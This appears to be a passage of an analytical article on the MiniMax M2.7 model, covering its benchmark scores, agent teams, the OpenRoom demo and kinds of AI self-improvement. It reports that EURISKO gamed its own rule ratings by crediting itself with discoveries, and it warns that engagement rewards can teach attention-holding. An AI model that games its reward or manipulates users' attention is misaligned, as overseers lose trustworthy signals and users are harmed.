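### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks in software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security, which an agent carries out by typing commands. Each task has its own tests, and the agent has to pass all of them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* names some of the tasks from an earlier edition, including configuring a web server, recovering a password, modernising a program in the old language COBOL and installing Windows XP.

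M2.7 scored 57.0%, or about 51 of the 89 jobs. GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%, or about 67 jobs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5%, or about 61. These gaps are much too large to dismiss, unlike those on SWE-bench Pro. A model can therefore be as good as its rivals at editing a project's code but clearly worse at operating the computer that holds it.

However, the models may not have been tested under the same conditions. MiniMax averaged four runs of M2.7 on a machine with eight virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, with a two-hour limit. It took some of the other models' scores from official reports, without marking which ones. If those tests allowed more time or used a different harness, that accounts for part of the gap.

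### GDPval-AA and an Elo of 1495

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tasks that OpenAI based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. One example in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is to make a one-page stage plan for a five-member touring band, showing where every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker goes, with numbered lists of the inputs and outputs. Other tasks require spreadsheets, slides or reports.

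Artificial Analysis runs the models in Stirrup, a harness it built that gives them a command line and web access. A judge then compares two models' results for the same task without knowing which model produced which. In the original GDPval, human experts make these comparisons. In spring 2026 Artificial Analysis used a single Google Gemini model instead, and it later switched to a panel of three models from different companies.

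The outcomes of many such comparisons produce an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Only the difference between ratings matters, so someone has to fix one of them. Artificial Analysis set GPT-5.1, running without its reasoning mode, at 1000. A rating of 1495 is 495 points higher, and the formula gives

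$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-495/400}}=0.945$$

So M2.7 should win about 19 out of 20 comparisons with GPT-5.1 in that mode.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gave M2.7 a rating of 1491 on launch day. Such small differences are normal, because ratings shift as new models and comparisons come in. The table uses the leaderboard's ratings from that day, with the strongest setting listed for each model:

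| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Share of comparisons M2.7 should win |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1667 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1633 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1606 | 34% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1462 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1316 | 73% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1202 | 84% |

The leaderboard supports MiniMax's statement that only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better. M2.7 ranked sixth, but the five entries above it were different settings of those three models. MiniMax's statement that M2.7 surpassed GPT-5.3 is less certain, because the ranges Artificial Analysis gives for their true ratings overlap (1459 to 1525 for M2.7 and 1430 to 1495 for GPT-5.3 Codex).

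An Elo rating measures which results a judge prefers, not how often they are correct or good enough to use. M2.7 could win most of its comparisons with spreadsheets that contain serious errors if the other models' spreadsheets looked worse.

The 50.0 in MiniMax's table is a rescaled rating, and for the same reason it doesn't mean that M2.7 completed half of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax*, a page on the company's models, says that ratings on this test are converted by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. For M2.7 that gives 995/2,000, or 49.75%, which rounds to 50. The same formula turns the other models' ratings into MiniMax's figures, so MiniMax evidently took this whole row from Artificial Analysis.

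M2.7's progress here was unusually fast. The first M2 had a rating of 1054. M2.5 reached 1202 about three and a half months later, and M2.7 added 289 points in 34 days. MiniMax attributes gains of this kind to new training data. It trained the model's office skills partly on the outputs of unnamed teacher models, so those outputs are at least as likely to explain this gain as M2.7's work on its own experiments.

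### Does M2.7 match Gemini 3.1 Pro?

MiniMax claims an exact tie with Gemini 3.1 Pro only for the machine-learning competitions. But in the conclusion of its technical report, it claims "parity with frontier systems an order of magnitude larger in per-step compute" in coding, office work, and reasoning and knowledge. The makers of those systems do not publish their sizes, so outsiders cannot check the compute claim, but they can test the parity claim using MiniMax's own scores.

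For Gemini, a simple count seems to support it. MiniMax gives scores for both models on 19 benchmarks. M2.7 leads on nine, trails on nine and ties on one. The table orders the 18 differences by size. It includes four benchmarks not described so far:

- HyperTask is an internal test of long application-building jobs, each with about 100 requirements.
- MEWC v2 is an internal selection of 100 hard problems from the Microsoft Excel World Championship.
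- SciCode asks for programs that solve scientific problems.
- AA-LCR asks questions whose answers require reasoning over long documents.

| M2.7 ahead | Points | M2.7 behind | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Modeling Pro (internal) | 21.4 | HLE | 16.7 |
| MEWC v2 (internal) | 21.1 | SciCode | 11.9 |
| HyperTask (internal) | 16.7 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 11.5 |
| VIBE-Pro (internal) | 14.6 | MMLU-Pro | 9.4 |
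| GDPval-AA | 9.0 | BrowseComp | 8.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 5.5 | GPQA-Diamond | 4.3 |
| NL2Repo (internal) | 3.9 | Toolathlon | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.0 | IFBench | 1.1 |
| MM Claw (internal) | 0.9 | AA-LCR | 0.7 |

Six of M2.7's nine leads, including the four largest, are on MiniMax's internal tests, where it never trails. On the 13 tests that other organisations designed, it leads on three, trails on nine and ties on one. Of those three leads, the one on SWE-bench Pro is small enough to be chance, and the 5.5-point lead on the AIME amounts to fewer than two of the exam's 30 problems.

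A company that builds its own tests tends to choose the kinds of task it has been working on, and it can adjust its training until the scores rise. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the measurement. These are good reasons to give the internal results less weight, but the scores of the other models show that MiniMax did not simply build tests that M2.7 wins:

| M2.7 compared with | Outside tests | Internal tests |
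|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ahead on 3, behind on 9, level on 1 | Ahead on 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ahead on 5, behind on 11 | Ahead on 1, behind on 5, level on 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ahead on 9, behind on 7 | Ahead on 1, behind on 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Ahead on 3, behind on 13 | Ahead on 1, behind on 4 |

M2.7 compares better with Sonnet 4.6 on the outside tests than on MiniMax's own. If MiniMax had designed its tests to flatter M2.7, the opposite would be more likely. The internal tests mostly cover building applications and office work. The Claude models and GPT-5.4 do well at both, while Gemini 3.1 Pro appears weak at both.

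GDPval-AA supports that reading for office work. Artificial Analysis ran the test in its own harness, and M2.7 still scored 175 rating points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge was a Gemini model, so any bias toward its own family's style would have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. M2.7's lead on the application tests is based only on MiniMax's own measurements.

M2.7 was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at spreadsheets and business documents, and probably at building applications, while Gemini was better at science, general knowledge, web search and terminal work. The even count of wins and losses doesn't show this difference, and it depends on how many tests of each kind MiniMax included. If MiniMax had replaced two of its Excel tests with two science tests, Gemini would probably have come out ahead.

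"Parity" describes the results against GPT-5.4 poorly. M2.7 trails it on 17 of the 21 benchmarks they share, often by more than ten points.

### How the harness affects the comparison

As in the machine-learning competitions, the choice of harness may favour some models over others. On SWE-bench Pro, NL2Repo and two further sets of software repairs, every model except GPT-5.4 ran in Claude Code, with MiniMax's own instructions replacing the standard ones. GPT-5.4 ran in OpenAI's Codex. The two Claude models and GPT-5.4 therefore used harnesses from their own makers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used a competitor's.

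M2.7 also ran in a competitor's product, but its training in many different harnesses should have prepared it for that. M2.5 had also got its best SWE-Bench Verified score in Claude Code, 4.1 points above its score in OpenCode. That gap is larger than the whole range of scores on SWE-bench Pro, so M2.7's 2.0-point lead over Gemini there could disappear if Gemini ran in a harness from Google.

In MiniMax's web-search tests, the same rule can affect models differently depending on the size of their context window, the amount of text they can take in at once. When a model has used more than 30% of its window, the test harness deletes all the model's earlier replies and search results so that the search can continue. M2.7's window holds 192,000 tokens, so the deletion comes at about 58,000. A model with a window five times as large could collect five times as much before losing anything.

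### The fall on MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 graduate-level questions, each with ten possible answers. M2.7 scored 81.8%, which is 3.4 points, or about 400 questions, below M2.5's 85.2%. On a test this long, chance typically shifts a score by only about a third of a point, so M2.7 is almost certainly worse at it than M2.5.

MiniMax prints both scores but does not comment on the fall. It writes that scores improved from M2 through M2.5 to M2.7 on every benchmark in one of its charts. That is correct, but the chart covers only the 11 benchmarks on which MiniMax has results for all three models, which do not include MMLU-Pro.

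One possible cause of the fall on MMLU-Pro is the emphasis on agent work. MiniMax warns that reinforcement learning on agent tasks alone can make a model lose general knowledge and reasoning ability. To prevent this, it mixes reasoning, coding, agent work and general questions at every stage, though it raises the share of coding and agent tasks in the later stages. If the mixture protected general knowledge only in part, a fall on MMLU-Pro would be expected. But M2.7 also rose by nine points on HLE, which is much harder and covers many subjects, so its knowledge did not decline in every area. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its main index in January 2026, before M2.7 came out, and provides no second measurement.

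### What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis published its results for M2.7 on 25 March 2026. At the time, its Intelligence Index combined ten benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. M2.7 scored 50, eight points more than M2.5. It tied with z.ai's GLM-5 and beat two other Chinese models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro (49) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (47).

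Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 on the same version of the Index, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the ranking from 31 May. Its lead over M2.7 was almost as large as M2.7's lead over M2.5. The two models look about even when MiniMax's internal tests are counted, but the Index includes none of those tests and puts Gemini clearly ahead.

On the benchmarks that both companies report, Artificial Analysis largely confirms the progress from M2.5 to M2.7:

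| Benchmark | Gain over M2.5 according to MiniMax | Gain according to Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 9.0 points | 9 points |
| SciCode | 4.0 | 4 |
| IFBench | 4.0 | 4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.6 | 3 |
| AA-LCR | 7.0 | 3 |

MiniMax says it followed Artificial Analysis' procedure for these tests, so the two sets of results should agree closely. They differ most on long documents, where Artificial Analysis found less than half the gain that MiniMax reported. Artificial Analysis also found a gain of five points on Terminal-Bench Hard, which consists of 44 difficult tasks from the earlier edition of Terminal-Bench. MiniMax reported a gain of 5.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Because the two tests use different tasks, this agreement is more informative than a repeat of the same test would be.

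Artificial Analysis found one large decline that MiniMax does not report. M2.7 scored 11 points lower than M2.5 on τ²-Bench Telecom. In this test, the model acts as a support agent for a telephone company while another language model plays the customer. The agent can change some settings itself but has to talk the customer through others. It succeeds only if the problem is fixed by the end, for example if the customer's mobile data works again. The test has 114 cases, so 11 points is equivalent to about 12 or 13 cases.

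In the same technical report, MiniMax used τ²-Bench to compare designs for the attention mechanism, but left it out of the comparison between finished models. The omission matters because τ²-Bench tests how well a model works with a person who has to carry out part of the job, which most of MiniMax's benchmarks do not.

A model hallucinates when it gives a false answer to a question it should have declined. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, which then had 6,000 difficult factual questions. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining counts as zero. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. M2.7 scored +1, and M2.5 scored −40.

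The hallucination rate looks only at questions that a model did not answer correctly, and gives the share on which it answered wrongly. It fell from 89% for M2.5 to 34% for M2.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 50% and that of Sonnet 4.6 was 46%. With the rate and the overall score, one can work out roughly what the two MiniMax models did with every 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
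|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 26 | 66 | 8 |
| M2.7 | 26 | 25 | 49 |

M2.7 knew no more of the answers than M2.5 but was far more willing to decline to answer, which is an improvement for anyone who relies on what it says. When it did answer one of these questions, it was wrong about half the time, so its hallucination rate of 34% does not mean that two-thirds of its answers were right. Gemini has a higher hallucination rate than M2.7 but is well ahead of it on HLE and MMLU-Pro, so M2.7's lower rate does not mean that it knows more.

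M2.7 produced about 87 million output tokens to complete the Index, 55% more than M2.5's 56 million. The price per token had not changed, but the bill rose about 40%, from $125 to $176. Users who switch from M2.5 could also pay noticeably more for the same work. Some of the improvement in M2.7's scores may come from the extra text, since models often do better when they reason at greater length.

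M2.7 was still cheap for its level:

| Model | Index | Output tokens | Cost of running the Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 50 | 87 million | $176 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | 110 million | $547 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 49 | 77 million | $348 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 89 million | $371 |

GLM-5 reached the same score as M2.7 at three times the cost. M2.7 used about 20% fewer tokens, but most of the difference comes from its lower price per token. This price difference is the strongest support for MiniMax's argument for a model that uses few of its weights at a time. Artificial Analysis's results support the claim that M2.7 offered a lot for its price, but its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 do not support the claim that M2.7 matched the best closed models.

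### M2.7 in late 2026

Newer models soon outscored M2.7. By 31 May, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 61 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 50 for M2.7, according to lmlearning.cn. GDPval-AA's rating scale has changed twice since M2.7's launch. In late November, its top 15 entries all belonged to models from July 2026 or later, led by Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis now lists M2.7 as deprecated and recommends MiniMax's M3 instead.

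## Agent teams and the OpenRoom demonstration

In the launch post, MiniMax also advertised two uses of M2.7 that depend on the model keeping to an assigned role. One is "native Agent Teams", in which several agents share a job. The other is OpenRoom, a demonstration in which a fictional character operates the apps on a simulated desktop.

### What makes several agents a team

An agent team is a group of agents with different roles that work on one task and exchange messages. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a similar feature, in which a lead agent assigns the work and combines the results. The agents share a task list and can message each other. Anthropic labels the feature experimental and leaves it off by default.

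In an agent team, a message from one member can change what another does before either has finished. An agent that calls a helper does not form a team with it. If the online shop's agent has a helper list every file that handles dates, the helper returns the list and its work ends. It cannot send back a question halfway through, or a warning that the fault probably lies elsewhere. Copies of a model that vote on an answer are not a team either, because they never communicate. Each copy solves the whole problem alone, and the harness picks the most common answer.

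### A team builds a prototype

The launch post includes a demonstration of a team that MiniMax uses to build product prototypes, but its text does not name the members. MiniMax gave more detail when it launched a product called Agent Team, a few months at most after M2.7. For programming, that product has at least four roles: leader, developer, tester and reviewer. Imagine that the online shop wants a prototype of a page that sends customers a voucher on their birthday:

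1. The leader decides whether the job needs a team at all, since a single agent can fix a typo more cheaply. It then writes a brief for the developer with the requirements, the relevant files and any forbidden actions, such as changing the payment code.
2. The developer builds the page and writes a hand-off file with its reasons, the risks it sees and suggestions for testing. The others read this file instead of the developer's whole trajectory.
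3. The tester invents some customers and runs the page. A customer born on 29 February gets no voucher in most years, so the tester sends the developer the failing test.
4. The developer replies that the brief says "on their birthday", and this customer has none this year. The leader decides that the voucher should go out on 28 February. The developer changes the code and the tester runs it again.
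5. The reviewer objects that the form asks for the year of birth, which a birthday voucher does not require. The developer answers that the year keeps children from signing up. The leader passes this question to the person who ordered the prototype.

MiniMax wants team members to challenge each other's "logical and ethical blind spots". The missing voucher is a logical one, and the unnecessary personal data is an ethical one.

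An ordinary program called the Team Engine keeps the exchange in order by moving each task through three states: producing, verifying and done. If verification fails, the engine wakes the agent that produced the work, so a developer cannot end the job just by saying that the page is finished.

MiniMax acknowledges that agent teams have drawbacks. Agents have to rewrite information at every hand-off, each member uses tokens to process whatever the whole team sees, and the leader has to merge the results into one product. The company also expects a team to take longer overall than a single agent that does the job in one pass.

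### Whether prompting is enough

MiniMax lists four things a model needs to work in a team: role boundaries, adversarial reasoning, protocol adherence and behavioural differentiation. In the example, the tester should leave rewriting the page to other agents, look for ways to make it fail, report failures in the agreed form, and notice different problems from the reviewer, even though both run on the same weights. According to MiniMax, these abilities "cannot be achieved through prompting alone" and the model has to internalise them, which means learning them in training.

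There is good evidence that prompts alone are not enough to keep agents in their roles. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 2,500 conversations in which pairs of agents negotiated over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. The customer's agent began to talk like the seller in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the subject. The strongest of three prompts told the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's business success, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still lost its role in roughly two-thirds of conversations. GPT-5 did so in at most 10%. Since the models had the same prompts, this difference probably comes from their training, as MiniMax's claim would predict.

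Long conversations make the problem worse. In the negotiations, the first slip came after seven or eight turns on average. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, asked a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to solve arithmetic problems and end with an answer line in a set format. The model always included the line when there was no extra text, but left it out of 25.5% of its responses when about 63,000 tokens of unrelated text came between the instruction and the problem, although the number was nearly always right. Similarly, a tester in a long project could still be good at finding faults but stop reporting them in the agreed way.

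The second half of MiniMax's claim, that the model must learn these abilities in training, is much less certain, because changes to the harness also help. When Shekkizhar and colleagues made agents state their role in a separate field of every message, the rate fell to 9%. That figure covers only GPT and Claude models and leaves out Gemini, so it overstates the improvement when set against the overall rates. Two later systems also work without new training:

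- *ATC* (2026) scores each message against the sender's role before the others see it, and has the agent rewrite messages that do not fit.
- *SPASM* (2026) shows each agent the conversation from its own point of view, so that it is less likely to copy a partner's slip.

MiniMax's own product relies on the same approach. In its account of Agent Team, the company wrote that permissions and limits "cannot rely only on Agent self-discipline" and need checks in the software. The Team Engine enforces part of the protocol that the launch post says a model must have learned to follow. Training and software can work together, but a team's success does not show which was responsible.

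### How training could teach teamwork

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* has no section on training teams, but three features of its reinforcement learning could teach parts of the skill.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* counts a message to a sub-agent as an action, just like a request to run a test. If messages of a certain kind tend to precede success, training makes the model more likely to send them.

MiniMax also trained M2.7 inside agents whose internal workings were not visible to Forge, so the requests that reached the model could come from a whole team. The model might answer one request as the developer and the next as the tester. MiniMax does not explain how it divides the reward among the team's members. If a page fails because the developer ignored a correct warning, a reward shared by the whole team would discourage the warning too.

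The third feature is a reward for finishing quickly:

$$r^{\text{speed}}=h\left(\frac{T_{\text{completion}}}{T_{\text{baseline}}}\right)$$

Here $T_{\text{completion}}$ is the time the attempt took, $T_{\text{baseline}}$ is a reference time for the task, and $h$ is a function that falls as the ratio rises. MiniMax multiplies this reward by a weight, $\beta$, and adds the result to the reward for success and the smaller rewards and penalties for behaviour along the way. It has not published $h$ or $\beta$.

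If a job has three two-minute subtasks and a reference time of six minutes, an agent that does them in sequence needs six minutes, so the ratio is 1. Three agents working in parallel need two minutes, so the ratio is one-third. If $h$ is 1 minus the ratio, the speed reward is 0 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Both cases take six minutes of agent work, so the parallel version saves time but not tokens. If the third subtask needs the result of the first, the job takes at least four minutes, and the speed reward is at most 0.33.

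A larger weight $\beta$ allows a greater loss of accuracy in exchange for speed. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure earns 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1. If working in sequence succeeds 90% of the time, it earns 0.9 points on average. Working in parallel earns an extra 0.067 points, so training favours it if it succeeds more than 83.3% of the time.

This reward can teach a model to divide work, but a single agent can also earn it by running three searches at once. It does not directly encourage agents to challenge a teammate. The reviewer's objection to the year of birth takes time, which lowers the speed reward, and it can raise the total reward only if the reward for success covers privacy.

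Neither the launch post nor the technical report includes a benchmark of agent teams. MiniMax also did not compare M2.7 with a model guided only by prompts, which it would need to do to support its claim. The company could have tested M2.5 and M2.7 in the same team setup, with the same prompts and software, and counted how often agents left their roles or missed a planted error. Suitable tests were beginning to appear. *AgentCollabBench* (2026), from the same month as the technical report, examines whether an instruction survives as several agents pass it on and whether a false belief spreads through the group.

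### When several agents beat one

Even a model that is good at teamwork may do better alone. A team usually uses more tokens than a single agent, and a single agent also improves when it has more tokens to think with, so a fair comparison gives both the same number of tokens.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, the single agent matched or beat the teams across three model families. An agent that reads another agent's summary cannot have more information than one that reads the original, so the summary helps the team only if the single agent handles the longer text badly.

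*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also held the number of reasoning tokens equal, across 260 combinations of model, task and team design. According to Anchan and Sen, teams did better on some kinds of task but up to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. One type of team needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent, so it had fewer reasoning tokens for each turn.

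A team's performance also depends heavily on who designs it. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) tested six systems that design teams automatically and found that many of their designs amounted to asking the same question repeatedly and voting. Plain voting did better in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. In *PACE* (2026), an audit of nine studies, the best of several such systems beat a single answer from one agent in half of its comparisons, and three others did so in 28% to 33% of theirs.

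In the same study, an expert-designed team did far better on a task that involved calculating the results of many investors' trades from long price tables. For each investor, separate agents found the prices and did the sums, while ordinary code directed the work. With GPT-5, the team scored 96.5, compared with 57.0 for voting, at 16% higher cost. The older GPT-4o gained only half a point from the same design, because dividing a job does not help a model that fails at the parts.

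Anchan and Sen explain these results as a trade-off. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, while a series of fresh agents loses information at each hand-off. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent gets about 1% of transactions wrong. The single agent's error rate rises with the length of its record, to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Each hand-off has about a 2% chance of losing something essential. Their formulas then give these chances of checking the whole ledger without a mistake:

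| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh agent for each transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% |
| 100 | Below 0.01% | 5% |

The two researchers chose these numbers for illustration, but they also tested the idea on a ledger task with gpt-oss-20b. They measured the two kinds of loss separately and used the results to predict that groups of agents handling five steps each would overtake a single agent at about ten steps. The groups won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but the researchers did not test shorter ledgers, where the single agent should win.

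For M2.7, this suggests that a team would be most useful on long jobs that divide into independent parts, such as a large application with separate components. The benefit of having one member check another's work is harder to judge, because if every member runs on M2.7, the tester may miss the same mistakes as the developer. MiniMax's design reduces this risk by making the tester rely on commands and tests, which provide evidence that rereading the code would not.

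### The 97% skill-adherence figure

The launch post reports that M2.7 achieved 97% compliance on MM Claw with 40 skills of more than 2,000 tokens each, which is the closest the post comes to measuring discipline. Some of M2.7's training trajectories were meant to teach it when and how to use skills.

MiniMax says in one sentence that M2.7 worked "with over 40 complex skills" in the test, and in another that it complied "across 40 complex skills". Neither description specifies whether the model had all the skills in context at once. If it did, they filled at least 80,000 tokens, or about two-fifths of its context window, and following the right one would be an achievement. The test was much easier if the model had one skill at a time.

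The company also does not say whether 97% is the share of individual instructions that M2.7 followed or the share of whole tasks in which it kept to the skill. In the first case, if mistakes are independent, M2.7 would follow every step of a 20-step skill only 54% of the time. In the second case, its compliance was much better. The company gives no figure for M2.5 or any other model, so readers cannot tell whether 97% is unusual. A model can also follow instructions and still fail the task, and M2.7's accuracy on MM Claw was 62.7%.

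The figure is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a team, because an agent could follow all 40 skills perfectly and still give way to every objection from a teammate. A skill is a fixed text that nobody in the conversation disputes. In a team, a tester has to keep to its role while a developer argues that a failure does not matter, and sometimes it has to accept that the developer is right.

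### OpenRoom

MiniMax built OpenRoom after noticing that people who gave their personal agents a character began to treat them like friends. The README of its repository, MiniMax's *VibeApps*, describes a desktop in a web browser with windows that users can drag and resize. It comes with nine apps: a music player, a diary, an e-mail program, a photo album, a news reader, an imitation of Twitter and three games. In *Show*, a post introducing the project, a developer explains that users create a character with a personality, choose a scenario, and talk to the character while it uses the apps.

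For example, a user might create a retired sea captain and ask to play chess. The harness gives the model the captain's personality, the conversation and the available actions, which each app lists in a file. The model responds with a request that names the chess app, the action and the move. The harness passes the request to the app over an event bus, a channel for messages between parts of a program, and the app updates the board on the user's screen. The agent can also read the app's data, so the captain can comment on the new position.

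The model chooses from a list of actions, and the app's code draws the board and carries out the chosen action. This makes the captain's moves more reliable than if the model had to find the pieces in a screenshot and click on them. The app's code also enforces the rules of chess, so it can reject an illegal move from the model.

According to the README, everything runs locally and users' data stay in the browser. This is true of the apps and their storage, but the agent needs a language model, and the user has to supply an API key for one. If that model runs on a company's servers, the conversation and any diary entries the agent reads are sent there. In the public version, a simple substitute replaces one component of the system that MiniMax itself runs.

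MiniMax says that AI wrote most of OpenRoom's code, but it does not name the model or give a percentage. Users can also have AI write new apps, using Anthropic's Claude Code. They describe what they want, such as a weather app, and an agent works through six stages, from analysing the request to placing the new icon on the desktop.

OpenRoom uses the MIT licence, which has none of the commercial restrictions on M2.7's weights. AIPowerStacks, a directory of AI tools, recorded 839 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) for OpenRoom in early May 2026. By September the repository had about 1,300 stars but only 41 commits, or saved sets of changes, as MiniMax and its contributors had published little further development.

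### Role-play training

The characters in OpenRoom draw on work that MiniMax began for its chat app Talkie. In an article on M2-her, a model for conversations with characters, MiniMax says that a good reply is hard to define but a bad one is fairly easy to recognise. A retired captain, for example, may answer a question warmly or rudely, but he should not forget that he is retired, speak the user's lines or walk through a locked door.

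MiniMax turned this idea into Role-Play Bench. One model plays both the character and the user for 100 turns, and another model counts the character's errors. M2-her ranked first overall on MiniMax's own test, but fifth for storytelling. MiniMax has not published a score for M2.7.

According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, role-play training for the M2 models begins with expert models with different writing styles playing out conversations with each other. MiniMax keeps the best of several replies, and a judge model rewrites flawed passages. MiniMax then uses real users' reactions for reinforcement learning. For M2-her, these included how often users asked for a different reply and how long they stayed. MiniMax filters these signals for bias and stops training early if the replies become too uniform. A reward for long sessions can still teach a model to hold people's attention whether or not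 that is good for them.

Some of this training might help with agent teams. MiniMax reports that models often give a line to the wrong character when a scene has several, and that M2-her keeps their voices distinct. A model that can stay in character for 100 turns may also be better at keeping to a role on an agent team, such as tester. MiniMax does not claim this link, and a tester has to find fault to be useful, whereas users reward a character for pleasing them.

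OpenRoom does not test the link either, since its README describes a single agent that operates all the apps. In the article on M2-her, MiniMax set a goal for later work of creating scenes where several agents, each with its own personality, share one world.

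## What kind of self-improvement this is

MiniMax uses "self-evolution" for several things M2.7 did: keeping notes, rewriting a harness and repairing training runs. Some of these changes last longer than others, and only some can lead to a better model. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) suggests asking where a system stores the result of each round.

### What a system can improve

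The smallest thing a system can improve is a single answer. The online shop's agent might reread its repair, notice that it breaks orders on 1 March, and correct it. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview of the field, does not count this as self-improvement, because the system starts the next task unchanged.

Memory lasts longer. In Reflexion, a 2023 method, a model writes a short review of each failure and rereads it when a similar task comes up. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a beginners' guide, reports that Reflexion scored 91% on a set of short Python problems, compared with the previous best of 80% by GPT-4. The model's weights did not change, so deleting the notes would remove the gain.

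A system can also improve its harness, as M2.7 did when it added loop detection. The check stays in the program and runs during every later task.

An AI system can also improve the experiments and code that train models. According to 雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, an agent at Moonshot AI watches training runs and, when one goes wrong, picks the closest match from 26 stored recovery plans. The agent affects the weights only indirectly, by helping to repair the run that produces them.

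Some systems help change the model's weights. In STaR, a 2022 method, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems. The attempts that reach the right answer become training data for a new version, which writes the next batch. A more recent method, Self-Rewriting, has a model edit its weights directly. 虎嗅网's overview reports that a model with 27 billion weights gained 6.6 percentage points on new mathematics problems this way, while smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

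Finally, a system can try to improve its ability to make improvements. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from 1981, solved problems with rules of thumb and also had rules for creating and changing rules. It won a national championship in a game of space battles two years running. But the changes it made to its rules were not always good ones. One rule earned a very high internal rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something.

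### The two conditions for recursion

Researchers often set two conditions for recursive self-improvement. Changes must persist into later tasks, and the improved system must be better at making the next improvement. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, met the first condition because the games changed its weights. It did not meet the second, because it became better at chess but not at training chess programs. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that AlphaZero learned within a fixed framework that people had designed.

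The second condition affects how gains build up. If the first round adds $g$ points and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the one before, the total after $n$ rounds is

$$G_n=g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}\qquad(r\neq1)$$

With a first gain of one point, ten rounds add 10 points if the gains are equal ($r = 1$). If $r$ is 1.1, ten rounds add 15.9 points, and the gains keep growing. If $r$ is 0.8, ten rounds add 4.5 points, and the total never passes 5 even with more rounds.

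Two effects combine in $r$, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models them separately. A more capable system makes research more productive, but further progress gets harder. If each round makes the system 10% better at finding improvements while the remaining improvements yield 20% less, $r$ is 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, and ten rounds add 6 points. This system meets the second condition even though its gains shrink. Conversely, scores may rise faster because someone bought more computers, while the system's ability to improve things stays the same.

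A rising score therefore cannot show whether a system has become a better improver. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same system with the same budget, and independent tests compare the results. MiniMax could run M2.7 in its old and new harnesses and give each version 100 rounds to improve a copy of the same third agent. If the version in the new harness produced an agent that did better on unseen tasks, M2.7 would have become a better improver.

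Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four of them compared the earlier and later procedures from identical starting points at equal cost. MiniMax has not published such a comparison for M2.7.

Results from other systems are mixed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent that had evolved in a loop took over running that loop. The final grade was 0.780, compared with 0.782 under the human-designed driver, and the researchers called this inconclusive. In another experiment, on designing rewards for a four-legged robot, runs scored 0.372 when the agent in charge could improve itself and 0.213 when it could not. This is evidence that such changes can help over a whole run, but it was not a swap test, because the two versions did not start from the same point at each stage.

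### The five-level scale

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that 35 Chinese researchers published on 10 September 2026, sorts systems by how much of the improvement process the AI controls. The levels in this table follow the summary in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), but the examples are invented.

| Level | What the AI controls | Example for a coding agent |
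|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out improvements that people designed | Engineers ask for a check against repetition, and the agent writes it |
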